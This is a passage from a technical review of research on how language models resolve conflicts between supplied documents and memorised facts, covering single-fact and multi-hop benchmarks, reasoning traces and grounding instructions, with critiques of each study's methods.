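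Much of this memory came from the question-answering training. On Natural Questions, the ratio was 27.1% for test questions whose answers had also appeared in that training and 1.5% for the rest. The study is therefore better evidence that models override documents with answers from this training than that they override them with general knowledge. Adding passages with swapped names to the training data reduced the 27.1% ratio to 1.9%.

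Chen and colleagues gave their models up to 100 passages and swapped the answer in all of them. The ratio fell to 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. It would be natural to conclude that 100 passages outweigh memory where one can't, but their other results point to training as the main cause:

| Passages per question in training | Passages per question in the test | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
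|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 14.1% | 34.8% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| 100 | 100 | 3.6% | 8.5% |

A model trained with 100 passages mostly followed the document even when tested with only one. On Natural Questions, 100 retrieved passages included the answer about 89% of the time, compared with 49% for a single passage, so this model had learned that the answer was usually in the passages. Longpre and colleagues had also found that training with worse retrieval made models rely more on memory.

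When Chen and colleagues changed the answer in only a random half of the passages that contained it, the model preferred the original answer by 52% to 25% on Natural Questions. They conclude that the model uses memory to choose between conflicting documents. That is probably part of the explanation, but the model may also have preferred passages that made sense. A randomly swapped name often makes a passage absurd, and the preference for the original answer weakened when they used more realistic alternatives.

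Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, tested this idea about absurd passages. Replacing "Washington D.C." with "London" produced a sentence in which London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." So they had ChatGPT write new passages supporting the false answers. One presented Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of France and described its royal palace and museums.

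They also checked the remembered answers more carefully. Each model wrote a passage supporting its own answer, and they kept the question only if the model gave the same answer after reading that passage. A separate model checked that this passage and the contradicting one supported their respective answers. In the final test, each model chose between the remembered answer, the contradicting answer and "uncertain".

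Models mostly gave their remembered answers when passages had names swapped in, but gave the passages' answers when the passages were fluent inventions. The table shows memorisation ratios on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, for different mixtures of passages.

| Model | Two passages against memory | One for, two against | One for, one against |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7% | 30.0% | 43.0% |
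| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 50.3% | 65.4% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 15.8% | 15.8% | 56.8% |

Xie and colleagues describe the last column as strong confirmation bias, a preference for evidence that agrees with what the models already hold. This is convincing for GPT-4, which chose its remembered answer half the time even when the passages contradicting it outnumbered those supporting it two to one. It is less convincing for the others. With one passage on each side, ChatGPT scored below the 50% expected from a model with no preference. PaLM 2's score depended heavily on order. It was 38.6% when the passage supporting its memory came first and 72.2% when that passage came second.

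In all these experiments the researchers invented the contradictions. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) instead gave each model real passages containing the right answers to questions it had got wrong from memory. Across six benchmarks and three models, the models repeated their wrong answers only 0.1% to 6.2% of the time. On HotpotQA, the only multi-hop benchmark of the six, Llama 2 7B repeated its wrong answer on 1.3% of questions, gave the right answer on 79.6% and gave a new wrong answer on 19.0%, so it misread the passage far more often than it repeated its answer from memory.

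When a model repeated one of its few errors, the wrong answer often also appeared in the passage. Asked who the main performer was at a Super Bowl halftime show, one model had answered "Beyoncé" from memory. The passage named Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest, and the model answered "Beyoncé" again. When Kortukov and colleagues added the wrong answer after each HotpotQA passage, under the label "Unrelated text", Llama 2 7B repeated its error 7.3% of the time instead of 1.3%. They call this parametric bias. But any stray name might mislead a weak model, so it would help to compare this result with the effect of adding a name the model had not given.

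Kortukov and colleagues attribute the low rate of repeated errors to their realistic documents. But they also tested a different kind of memory. Longpre and colleagues kept only questions the model had answered correctly, while Kortukov and colleagues kept only those it had answered wrongly. A wrong answer may be little more than a guess, which a document should easily override.

### The three-regime account

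*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* proposes that such results conflict only because researchers have compared different situations. It distinguishes three, each with its own main influence on whether the model follows the document:

| Situation | Main influence |
|---|---|
| The model sees a contradicting document and nothing that brings up its own answer | How coherent the document is |
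| The model's own answer is also in play, for instance because it has just stated it | How well the model knows the fact |
| The instructions say which source to use | The instructions |

The paper tests the scheme on five models, using 450 PopQA questions and one-sentence contradictions such as "The director of *Supercock* is David Nutter." In the second situation, the model first answered the question, and the next message introduced the contradicting sentence as a new source that disagreed. The paper uses a subset of 100 questions to test the effect of instructions. The table shows how often each model gave the document's answer.

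| Model | Sentence alone | After stating its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

When told to use only the document, all five followed it at or near 100% of the time.

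Popularity mattered in the second situation, as the scheme predicts. After stating its own answer, GPT-5.5 switched to the document's answer on 94.6% of the least popular questions and 71.0% of the most popular. Claude, Llama and DeepSeek showed similar differences. But Gemini switched at nearly the same rate regardless of popularity, and Llama also adopted the document's answer less often on popular questions when it saw the sentence alone, where the scheme predicts little effect.

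The second situation also changed more than one thing. The model's earlier answer was part of the prompt, so repeating it could reflect consistency with the conversation as well as memory. Telling the model that a source disagreed may also have made it less likely to accept that source. The effect of popularity suggests that memory plays some part, but the experiment can't show how much.

The paper describes instructions as the most powerful influence, which holds for four of the models. For DeepSeek, stating its own answer first lowered the rate more than changing the instructions did, by 43 points compared with 29. However, about a quarter of its replies after stating an answer matched neither source.

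The scheme is weaker as an explanation of the earlier studies. The paper didn't vary the coherence of its documents, so support for the part about coherence still comes mainly from Xie and colleagues, who tried both swapped names and fluent passages on the same models. The paper also reports that Longpre and colleagues' models ignored the document about 47% of the time, but in the figures that Chen and colleagues list, the models followed the document 47% of the time and kept the original answer 17% of the time. Longpre and colleagues' results therefore disagree with those of Xie and colleagues less than the paper suggests.

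Another of the four contradictions the paper describes is between two experiments by Xie and colleagues, one of which it credits to different authors. The paper also proposes that Chen and colleagues found low ratios because a large number of documents overwhelms memory. This doesn't fit the model that trained on 100 passages and still followed a single one.

The scheme is a useful reminder to check what the model saw and was told before comparing two rates, but it doesn't reliably predict what a given model will do. It also leaves out whether the remembered answer was right, which the paper's data suggest can matter. When the prompt reminded Llama of its earlier answer, Llama followed the document on 83.0% of the questions it had first got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right. The other four models showed no significant difference.

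### When the task calls for memory

Sun and colleagues varied the task more systematically. They took questions with at least two defensible answers and identified which answer each model favoured. They then gave the model a passage that agreed with that answer, one that plausibly contradicted it, or one that implausibly contradicted it. One question was about the origin of the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If a model answered that a boulder from an asteroid impact had made them, a passage attributing them to Mars's gravity would be a plausible contradiction, and one attributing them to a dance party would be an implausible one.

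The same passages then appeared in several tasks. In one, the model had to copy the sentence that answered the question, and contradictions made little difference. In another, it had to ignore the passage and answer from memory. The table shows accuracy on that task, where the correct answer was always the one the model had favoured.

| Model | Agreeing passage | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
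|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89.2% | 33.7% | 71.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.7% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8% | 48.5% | 62.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.6% | 18.4% | 51.4% |

GPT-5.2's fall of 55.5 points shows that an instruction to ignore a passage doesn't remove its influence. But the first column doesn't measure memory alone, because an agreeing passage also supplies the answer. A test with no passage would show how much of the fall came from the contradiction and how much from losing that help. The 33.7% figure also doesn't measure factual accuracy, because the questions have more than one defensible answer. A changed answer may be reasonable even though it violates the instruction.

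These results seem hard to reconcile with those for GPT-5.5, which followed the document only 6.1% of the time when told to use its own knowledge. The model is newer, but the tests also differ. *Three Regimes* used a single bare sentence about a stable fact and warned that the document might contain errors. Sun and colleagues used fuller passages on disputed questions, without that warning. Their prompt also allowed more than one choice, and a model that listed both answers would presumably have been marked wrong. Any of these differences could matter, and running both tests on one model would help narrow down which ones do.

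In a further task, the models were told to answer only from the passage. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with agreeing ones, so its own knowledge interfered even when it was supposed to rely on the passage. For Mistral-7B, this finding depends on the set-up. Its score fell from 65.3% with agreeing passages to 28.5% with plausible contradictions in the main experiment, but rose from 44.8% to 57.5% in a separate check on the wording of instructions. Mistral's losses on the memory task appeared in both set-ups.

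Adding an explanation of why the contradicting answer was right made models follow the passage more, and Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on the memory task fell from 25.7% to 4.1%. Repeating the passage to reach about the same length helped on the passage-only task and lowered accuracy on the memory task by less.

The conflict can also affect grading when a model is the grader. Sun and colleagues found that, on 50 answers, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less than they agreed with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.79 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). In one case the passage recommended motor oil for toothache, and GPT-4o rejected an answer that matched the passage because the advice was dangerous. A conflict study that uses such a grader may underestimate how often models follow false documents.

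### What moves the balance

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) used 31 open models to repeat a 2023 experiment by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick and find out which factors matter across models. The prompts state, for example, that the capital of Poland is London and then ask for the capital of Poland. They extended the experiment to five other kinds of fact, including who wrote a book and who founded a company.

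Larger models tended to answer from memory more often, with a correlation of 0.53 between size and the rate of remembered answers. Longpre and colleagues had seen the same trend in T5. Part of the reason is that small models have memorised fewer facts. GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't name a single author even when the prompt contained no contradiction, so they had no remembered answer to give. A low rate of remembered answers can therefore mean that a model never learned the facts, which is why the other studies recorded the model's own answer first.

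Models also relied more on memory for countries that people write about often, but this pattern was clear in only 17 of the 31 models and absent from Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on enough text may have learned even the rarer countries well. But their frequency figures come from general text and may not match these models' training data.

The further training that turns a raw model into an assistant had no consistent effect on how often models gave remembered answers. Averaged over the six kinds of fact, it lowered the rate by 12.7 points in the Qwen3 family and raised it by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral 3.

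The wording of the question mattered most. Given the same contradicting statement, Qwen3-14B gave the remembered capital 0% of the time in the standard question-and-answer format, but 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" for the model to complete. Perhaps the question-and-answer format resembles a reading exercise, while "of course" suggests common knowledge.

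All 31 models followed the context more often when a coherent passage of about 120 tokens (words or pieces of words) replaced the bare contradiction, typically by 19 points. This agrees with Xie and colleagues, but the passage's extra length may account for part of the increase. Inserting an unrelated paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the rate at which Pythia-2.8B followed the statement from 29% to over 90%. The same paragraph lowered that rate in several Qwen3 and Ministral models.

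Fouilhé and colleagues used raw text prompts without the formatting that chat models normally receive, and allowed only ten tokens for a written answer. These conditions put reasoning models at a disadvantage and may exaggerate the effect of small changes in wording. Even so, a 95-point swing is a good reason not to call a model stubborn or compliant based on one prompt.

### What following the document is worth

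Following a contradicting document is a success if the document is right and a failure if it is wrong. Suppose that a model always gives either its remembered answer or the document's, that exactly one of them is true, and that the model follows the document at the same rate $f$ in either case. If the document is right in a share $w$ of conflicts, the model's accuracy on them is

$A = wf + (1 - w)(1 - f)$

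A model that follows the document in 98% of conflicts ($f = 0.98$) would answer 93% of them correctly if 95% of the documents were right, but only 12% if 10% were right. If half were right, it would answer 50% correctly, and so would a model that never followed the document.

Kortukov and colleagues' models were right to follow the documents, because their remembered answers were wrong and the passages were real. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed invented sentences 99.1% of the time, which is alarming if users want the truth but correct if the system's job is to report what a document contains. Xie and colleagues used both true and false passages. The one about Néma was false, but another correctly named Otto Preminger as the producer of *The Cardinal* when the model had remembered someone else. Their memorisation ratio does not distinguish between giving up "Paris" and giving up the wrong producer.

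A system that is supposed to give true answers should be judged by how much more often it follows documents that correct its errors than documents that contradict what it has right. Both rates should be measured with the same model, prompt and style of document, so that only the truth of the document changes. Plausibility is a poor substitute for truth in such a test, because Xie and colleagues' false passages were fluent enough for the model that wrote them to adopt their answers.

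## Contradictions inside a chain of facts

When a document contradicts a single remembered fact, a model that accepts the document only has to repeat what it says. In a chain of facts, changing one fact should also change which fact the model needs at the next hop.

Suppose the prompt asks where the director of *Jaws* was born and includes one document, which names Ridley Scott as the director but gives no birthplaces. A model that relies on the document for the director then has to recall Scott's birthplace (South Shields, England) instead of Spielberg's.

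| Answer | Director | Birthplace | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Shields | context | memory | The model accepted the false fact and joined it to a remembered one |
| Cincinnati | memory | memory | The document did not change the answer |
| A refusal | unclear | unclear | Neither source produced an answer |

"South Shields" is the most informative of these responses because the model can't have copied it from the prompt and wouldn't produce it from ordinary knowledge of *Jaws*. "Cincinnati" doesn't show whether the model overlooked the document or processed it and rejected it. A refusal could mean that the model detected the contradiction, that it accepted Scott as the director but couldn't recall his birthplace, or that it could recall the birthplace but withheld it because the document didn't state it. Asking for Scott's birthplace separately, without the document, would at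 least show whether the model could recall it.

To test whether a model can combine its memory with the document, it is better to change an early hop and leave out the later ones than to change the last hop. If the document instead gave Spielberg's birthplace as Toledo, the model could just copy that answer.

### False premises and remembered facts

*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) studies this combination. Its opening example is the question of which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. To answer "Italy", a model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but keep the fact that the tower is in Paris.

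In each prompt to a commercial model, they told the model to assume that one event causes another, then asked a yes-or-no question about causes. They tested GPT-4o with and without a chain of thought, GPT-5 in its thinking mode, and a copy of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 160 worked examples.

| Premise | Example | Accuracy without fine-tuning | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with memory | Excessive rain causes flooding. Does it cause infrastructure damage? | 90–100% | 90–100% |
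| Adds something new | Excessive rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60–75% | about 90% |
| Contradicts memory | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand. Does it promote cactus growth? | near 50% | slightly higher |
| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | high, with GPT-5 nearly perfect | higher than the ordinary GPT-4o |

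The models did no better than chance when the premise contradicted facts they had memorized, since guessing would score 50%. Yamin and colleagues conclude that models often fall back on memory alone, but a model that used only memory would get nearly all of these questions wrong if every false premise reversed the correct answer. A score of 50% fits guessing better, or following the premise about half the time. We can't tell from a "yes" or "no" which fact a model used, as we could from an answer like "South Shields".

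Some of the questions also have debatable answers. The prompt asks the model to assume that rain expands deserts, but not that rain has stopped watering plants. Someone who accepts the premise could also doubt that bigger deserts mean more cactus growth. A language model generated the chains of events, so other reference answers may be equally debatable. Knowing how often people agree with them would help.

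Yamin and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch, to rule out effects of the training that companies use to make models factual. The networks learned an invented set of facts until they could answer two-hop questions they had never seen. Fine-tuning then introduced false premises, of which a third changed the first hop, a third changed the second, and a third were irrelevant.

The networks quickly learned to repeat whatever entity the premise named, which is the correct answer when the premise changes the second hop, as in the Toledo example. They never did well on questions with irrelevant premises, even though these made up a third of the training examples. Among real language models, Llama 3.1 8B also got worse at ignoring irrelevant premises after fine-tuning, while GPT-4o got better.

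General forgetting doesn't explain the failure, because the same kind of network reached 100% accuracy when Yamin and colleagues fine-tuned it to write out both hops of ordinary questions. Mixing false premises into the original training brought accuracy close to 100% on even the hardest of the three types. So these networks can learn when to override a remembered fact, but it is hard to teach them this after the original training.

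*Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a less discouraging result. It uses MQuAKE, an existing set of multi-hop questions paired with edited facts. In one, the model must name the capital of the country where Ivanka Trump's spouse is a citizen, and the prompt states that Jared Kushner is a citizen of Canada. The model has to recall that Kushner is her husband and that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. The structure is the same as in the Ridley Scott example, with one more remembered fact at the start.

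Four small open models answered 54% to 67% of such questions correctly after seeing one worked example, and 58% to 75% after seeing five. All four are much weaker than GPT-5, so the poor results on cause and effect probably don't reflect a general inability to combine a false premise with memory. But the MQuAKE score mixes easy and hard edits. Of the four worked examples printed in the paper, two require only copying the answer from the edit. One of these states that Volkswagen Group owns Chevrolet and asks who owns the developer of the Chevrolet Corvette. Separate scores for edits that don't contain the answer would show how much the models recalled.

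Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, gave models true updates instead of false premises. One question asks where the spouse of the current UK prime minister was born. If a model still remembers Rishi Sunak as prime minister, the prompt tells it that Keir Starmer now holds the office. To find each model's gaps, the researchers asked it about every fact in the chain ten times. They supplied a fact only if the right answer wasn't the most common response, so the model had to recall the rest.

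The tests covered versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, along with GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini, on programming, mathematics and questions like this one. The updates helped surprisingly little, and sometimes models did worse with them than with no added facts. Supplying more facts lowered performance further. Some prompts pooled the missing facts from several questions, so distraction may explain part of that decline.

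Feng and colleagues found that some responses failed to use the supplied facts, while others used them but reasoned badly. Only the first kind of failure could mean that the model answered from memory instead. Even then, the model may not have had a settled answer in memory, because their check fails both a model that gives ten different wrong answers and one that answers "Rishi Sunak" ten times.

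### ConFiQA: one false hop or all of them

*Context-DPO* also introduced ConFiQA, a benchmark of 18,000 questions about well-known entities in Wikidata. One of its three equal parts tests a single false fact. The other two use chains of two to four hops. In MR (Multi-hop Reasoning) one hop is false, and in MC (Multi-Conflicts) every hop is false.

An MR question asks for the currency of the country that produced *Gully Boy*, an Indian film. The edited context presents the film as American, then truthfully describes the United States and its dollar. An MC question asks for the head of state of the English footballer Bobby Moore's country of citizenship. The context presents Moore as American and Željko Komšić, a Bosnian politician, as the US president. Unlike the document about Ridley Scott, these contexts supply every hop, so a model can answer from them without recalling anything.

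The table gives the percentage of responses with the context's answer, followed by the percentage with the original one.

| Model | Single fact | MR: one hop false | MC: every hop false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5 / 25.6 | 45.4 / 26.8 | 38.8 / 24.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8 / 44.3 | 30.6 / 44.1 | 21.7 / 33.4 |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0 / 43.3 | 21.7 / 48.7 | 10.0 / 43.7 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 32.6 / 38.3 | 20.3 / 45.3 | 8.7 / 32.3 |
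| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 27.4 / 48.3 | 17.3 / 41.3 | 21.1 / 52.3 |
| GPT-4o | 12.1 / 56.7 | 8.1 / 48.6 | 1.6 / 30.3 |

Bi and colleagues summarise these results with the memorisation ratio, which for GPT-4o rises from 82.5% on single facts to 94.8% on MC. GPT-4o gave the original answer much less often on MC, however, in 30.3% of responses compared with 56.7% on single facts. The ratio rose because the model almost stopped giving the context's answer, and 68% of its MC responses matched neither answer. The higher ratio therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4o relies more on memory when more of the chain is false.

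Those unmatched responses may include the most interesting ones. A model that accepted Moore as American and then recalled the real US president at the time would have answered "Joe Biden", which is this question's equivalent of "South Shields". The scoring counts only "Komšić" and "Charles III", so it would group "Joe Biden" with refusals and mistakes. The MR question can't reveal this route, because the US currency is the dollar both in the context and in reality. Rescoring the MC responses to count mixed answers would take little work and be worthwhile.

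Bi and colleagues then trained models to prefer responses based on the context over those based on memory. For Qwen2 7B, this raised the share of MC responses that gave the context's answer from 10.0% to 54.9%. The training examples also came from ConFiQA, so the model may have partly learned the benchmark's style. However, accuracy on MQuAKE improved as well.

Newer models appear to follow ConFiQA's contexts far more often. *OCC-RAG* reports memorisation ratios between 6.9% and 13.1% for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, averaged over the three parts. In 2024, six of the eight models that Bi and colleagues tested exceeded 50% on every part. Differences in prompts or scoring may explain some of the change. *OCC-RAG* gives credit whenever the context's answer appears in the response, while Bi and colleagues gave none if the response also contained the original answer.

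The average can also mask poor performance on longer chains of false facts. In *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), a baseline that received the full context scored 58.5 on single facts, 50.3 on MR and 28.0 on MC.

*CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) replaced the answer to every hop in MuSiQue questions with an invented entity. A question about who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF* would keep *UHF*, but the documents would give an invented company and founder. Gemini 2.5 Pro's exact-match score fell from 59.1% to 50.9%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 35.0% to 24.8%. Adding documents that supported plausible but wrong chains of facts lowered the scores further, to 47.7% and 19.3%, although another table gives Gemini 44.3% on what seems to be the same test.

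Yun and colleagues attribute the first drop to the difficulty of overriding memory. But they don't report how often models gave the original answers, so the renaming or rewriting itself may have caused the drop.

GPT-4o was tested on both benchmarks. It gave the context's answer on only 1.6% of ConFiQA's MC questions but scored 39.6% on CRiT-QA, even with the misleading documents included. For CRiT-QA, Yun and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only the context, had a model rewrite whole passages to make them coherent, and used invented names that didn't conflict with what GPT-4o had learned. ConFiQA instead puts real people in absurd roles. As with single facts, how often a model follows a false chain seems to depend heavily on how the researcher presents it.

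The kind of fact may matter too. *Large Language Models Still Face Challenges in Multi-Hop Reasoning with External Knowledge* (Zhang, 2024) tested text-davinci-002, an early GPT-3.5 model, on 100 questions from each of two benchmarks. False context lowered accuracy on QASC, a set of two-hop science questions, from 97% to 75%, and the model gave the original answer 20% of the time. On bAbI, a set of simple puzzles, Zhang reversed statements such as "Mice are afraid of cats", but the model still solved 48 of the 50 answerable puzzles, down from all 50. The puzzles also contain facts that exist only in the text, such as "Emily is a wolf", which may have made the model attend more closely to the text.

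### Stale reasoning and changed evidence

An answer of "Cincinnati" can also come from reasoning that the model wrote earlier. Suppose a model reads accurate documents and writes that Spielberg directed *Jaws* and was born in Cincinnati. A program then swaps in documents that give a different birthplace and asks for the final answer. If the model repeats "Cincinnati", it may be copying its earlier reasoning rather than answering from memory.

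Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, tested this on HotpotQA and MuSiQue. They replaced the answer throughout the gold documents, for example by changing Jimmy Fallon's birthplace. Each model wrote a reasoning trace from one version of the documents, original or altered, and then answered the question using that trace and the other version.

They asked for the answer in two ways. In a continuation, the trace was in the model's own thinking block, after the documents, and the model answered directly after it. In a separate request, thinking was switched off and the model received the question, the trace and then the documents as ordinary input. The table shows how often each model followed the current documents.

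| Model | HotpotQA, continuation | HotpotQA, separate request | MuSiQue, continuation | MuSiQue, separate request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.0% | 78.0% | 11.8% | 62.1% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 13.6% | 74.2% | 9.5% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.1% | 60.1% | 10.7% | 40.7% |

For Gemma4-E4B and Qwen3-14B, input order explains most of the gap. In the separate request, moving the trace after the documents closed 60% to 91% of it. Order mattered less for gpt-oss-20b. Distractors also made models less likely to follow the changed evidence in a separate request. On MuSiQue, the rate at which gpt-oss-20b followed it fell from 62.1% to 41.3%.

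Telling Qwen3-14B to verify its earlier reasoning trace, and to follow the documents if the two disagreed, didn't help. The model followed the documents in 12.9% of HotpotQA conflicts, slightly less often than without the instruction. When it instead reasoned afresh over the current documents, with the old trace presented as possibly outdated notes, it followed the documents in 86.6% of conflicts but generated about twice as much text.

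Researchers usually test whether a model depends on its reasoning by deleting the reasoning trace and checking whether accuracy falls. Li and colleagues found that deletion lowered accuracy by about the same amount in both set-ups, with differences of at most 4.7 points. That test would therefore not have revealed the large difference in how models handled a conflict.

Li and colleagues ran each conflict in both directions to separate the influence of the trace from that of memory. When the trace gave the invented answer and the documents gave the true one, memory should have led models to the documents' answer. Yet in continuations, models still followed the trace 60% to 85% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark, which memory can't explain.

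Models followed the trace more often when it gave the true answer, which agreed with their memory, and the documents gave the invented one. With separate requests on HotpotQA, the rate at which Qwen3-14B followed the trace rose from 21.2% to 46.9%. The increase may come from memory or from edited documents that still hint at the true answer.

The edits in this study always changed the final answer, so they don't test whether a model updates the rest of the chain when the first fact changes. Replacing Spielberg with Scott after the model has written its reasoning would be a harder test, because the model would have to discard the old birthplace and recall a new one.

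### How edited documents can mislead

Facts in a text depend on each other, so changing one often makes the text contradict itself. ConFiQA's edited passage on *Gully Boy* calls it an "American Hindi-language" film but still mentions the streets of Mumbai. Another passage names Dan Romer as the composer of the *Raiders of the Lost Ark* score, then twice refers to the music as Williams's. Bi and colleagues presented Llama 2 7B's answer, "John Williams", as a stubborn response based on memory, but the passage itself also supported that answer.

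An example about Angela Merkel is worse. The question is what position she held in the Christian Democratic Union. The edit makes her a UNICEF Goodwill Ambassador, but the passage still describes her as the party's leader. Mistral 7B answered that she was its leader, and the paper labels this a stubborn response too. Both examples concern single facts, and a four-hop chain with every hop changed gives more chances for such mistakes.

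Contradictions between supplied sources can change scores greatly. In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026), models received both passages of text and facts from a database. Qwen3-8B's exact-match (EM) score fell from 76.3% to 7.6% when the conflict was in the database facts, but only to 52.4% when it was in the text. A model's preference for one supplied source over another can therefore look like reliance on memory if a researcher doesn't notice that the sources contradict each other.

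Even a flawless edit to one document can contradict another document, as could happen in LastingBench. For example, an article edited to say that Scott directed *Jaws* is no longer convincing beside a biography that lists the film among Spielberg's works.

The problem grows when researchers put many edited documents into one searchable collection, because different questions may need different versions of the same fact. *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) calculates that, for 1,000 of ConFiQA's MR questions, at most 356 of the false versions could coexist without contradicting each other.

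Screening the edited questions helps but can bias the results. Li and colleagues discarded edits that left the old answer, a listed alias or a revealing surname in the documents. They then kept a question only if another model gave the original answer from the original documents and the new answer from the edited ones. Of 942 edited HotpotQA questions, 683 passed, as did 417 of 674 from MuSiQue. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a translation or an unchanged fact could still reveal the old answer. The check also removes edits that the other model did not follow, so the remaining questions may overstate how often models follow documents.

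Some models correct an edited fact as if it were an error. Given a passage that named Hikaru Nakamura as the author of *The Silmarillion*, Llama 3 8B answered that J.R.R. Tolkien wrote it, "not Hikaru Nakamura". This answer clearly responds to the passage, but ConFiQA's scoring doesn't distinguish it from one that makes no use of the passage.

A model might likewise correct the document about Ridley Scott and answer "Cincinnati", which would be a failure only if the user wanted to know what follows from the document. Starting the question with "Suppose that Ridley Scott directed *Jaws*" makes clear that the user does want this. In this respect, Yamin and colleagues' premises are fairer than ConFiQA's edited passages, which present false statements as fact.

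## Telling models to use only the supplied facts

An instruction is the easiest way to change how much a model relies on memory, because the question and the documents stay the same. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1*, a guide for developers, suggests two wordings. One limits the model to the supplied documents and tells it to decline if they don't contain the answer. The other lets the model add basic knowledge of its own if it is confident, since it sometimes needs this to connect concepts. For a multi-hop question, only the second wording lets the model fill in a missing hop from memory.

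### Strict and permissive prompts

*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) compared the two kinds of instruction on 125 questions about Wikidata entities, in 30,841 trials on six models: GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models received lists of facts, usually 50, instead of documents. Canedo chose the facts with the database query that comes with each question, so that they included the chain leading to the answer as well as distractors about nearby entities.

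The strict prompt tells the model to answer "using only the provided facts" and to use a fixed format, with a short answer followed by the supporting facts. The permissive prompt tells the model to use the information "along with your own knowledge" and sets no format. The table gives average F1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Facts supplied | Strict prompt | Permissive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct facts | 0.579 | 0.627 |
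| Facts for a different question | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| None | 0.035 | 0.299* |

*This score comes from a third prompt, which told the model to answer to the best of its knowledge. Canedo often calls it permissive but never ran the permissive prompt itself without facts.

When no facts were supplied, the strict prompt cut the score that the models could reach from memory by nearly nine-tenths. A reworded version lowered the score further, to 0.019. The models still had the knowledge, but they followed the instruction and declined to answer. A closed-book test with a strict instruction therefore measures obedience more than memory, so it is worth checking the prompt behind any closed-book score.

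### What unrelated facts do to recall

Under the permissive prompt, replacing the correct facts with those for a different question lowered F1 from 0.627 to 0.231. Most of that drop comes from losing the correct facts rather than from the unrelated facts suppressing the models' memory. F1 with the unrelated facts was only 0.068 lower than with no facts at all.

Even this figure is uncertain, because the two scores come from different prompts. Canedo acknowledges that the wording could account for some or all of the 0.068, but still treats that figure as an upper limit on the suppression. That doesn't quite follow, because the change of wording could also have hidden some suppression. If the score with the permissive prompt and no facts would have been 0.35, the true effect would be about 0.12.

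Models also varied widely around the average. GPT-5 scored higher with unrelated facts (0.387) than with none (0.334), and so did GPT-5 Mini. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell to 0.027 with unrelated facts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash also lost nearly all of its score. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that irrelevant documents often made GPT-4o answer "unknown" but rarely had this effect on o1.

The correct answers that the models still gave when supplied with unrelated facts almost certainly came from memory. The models scored 0.551 on questions they could already answer without any facts and 0.006 on those they couldn't.

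Unrelated facts did no measurable harm when the correct ones were also present. Canedo tested four models with the strict prompt, keeping the chain of correct facts but replacing all the distractors with facts for another question, and F1 changed by 0.003.

### A finding that Canedo withdrew

Canedo's first results seemed to show that correct facts made models worse at longer questions. The comparison went as follows:

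1. Give the models the correct facts and the strict prompt.
2. For the baseline, take the facts away. An instruction to use only the supplied facts now seems pointless, so take that away as well.
3. Subtract the baseline score from the score with facts.

The facts appeared to help at one and two hops but lower F1 by 0.082 at three hops and by 0.338 at four. Canedo interpreted this as the lists of facts interfering with multi-hop reasoning.

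The second step changes two things at once, because only the models without facts could fall back on memory. Canedo therefore reran the baseline with the strict prompt. The approximate figures in the table below are calculated from other differences that Canedo reports.

| | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct facts, strict prompt | 0.823 | 0.567 | 0.311 | 0.208 |
| No facts, free to use memory | about 0.17 | about 0.31 | about 0.39 | 0.545 |
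| No facts, strict prompt | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.044 | 0.061 |
| Original difference | about +0.65 | about +0.26 | −0.082 | −0.338 |
| Difference with the same prompt | +0.809 | +0.521 | +0.268 | +0.147 |

The original difference is the benefit of the facts minus the cost of forbidding memory. At four hops,

$0.147 - (0.545 - 0.061) = -0.337$

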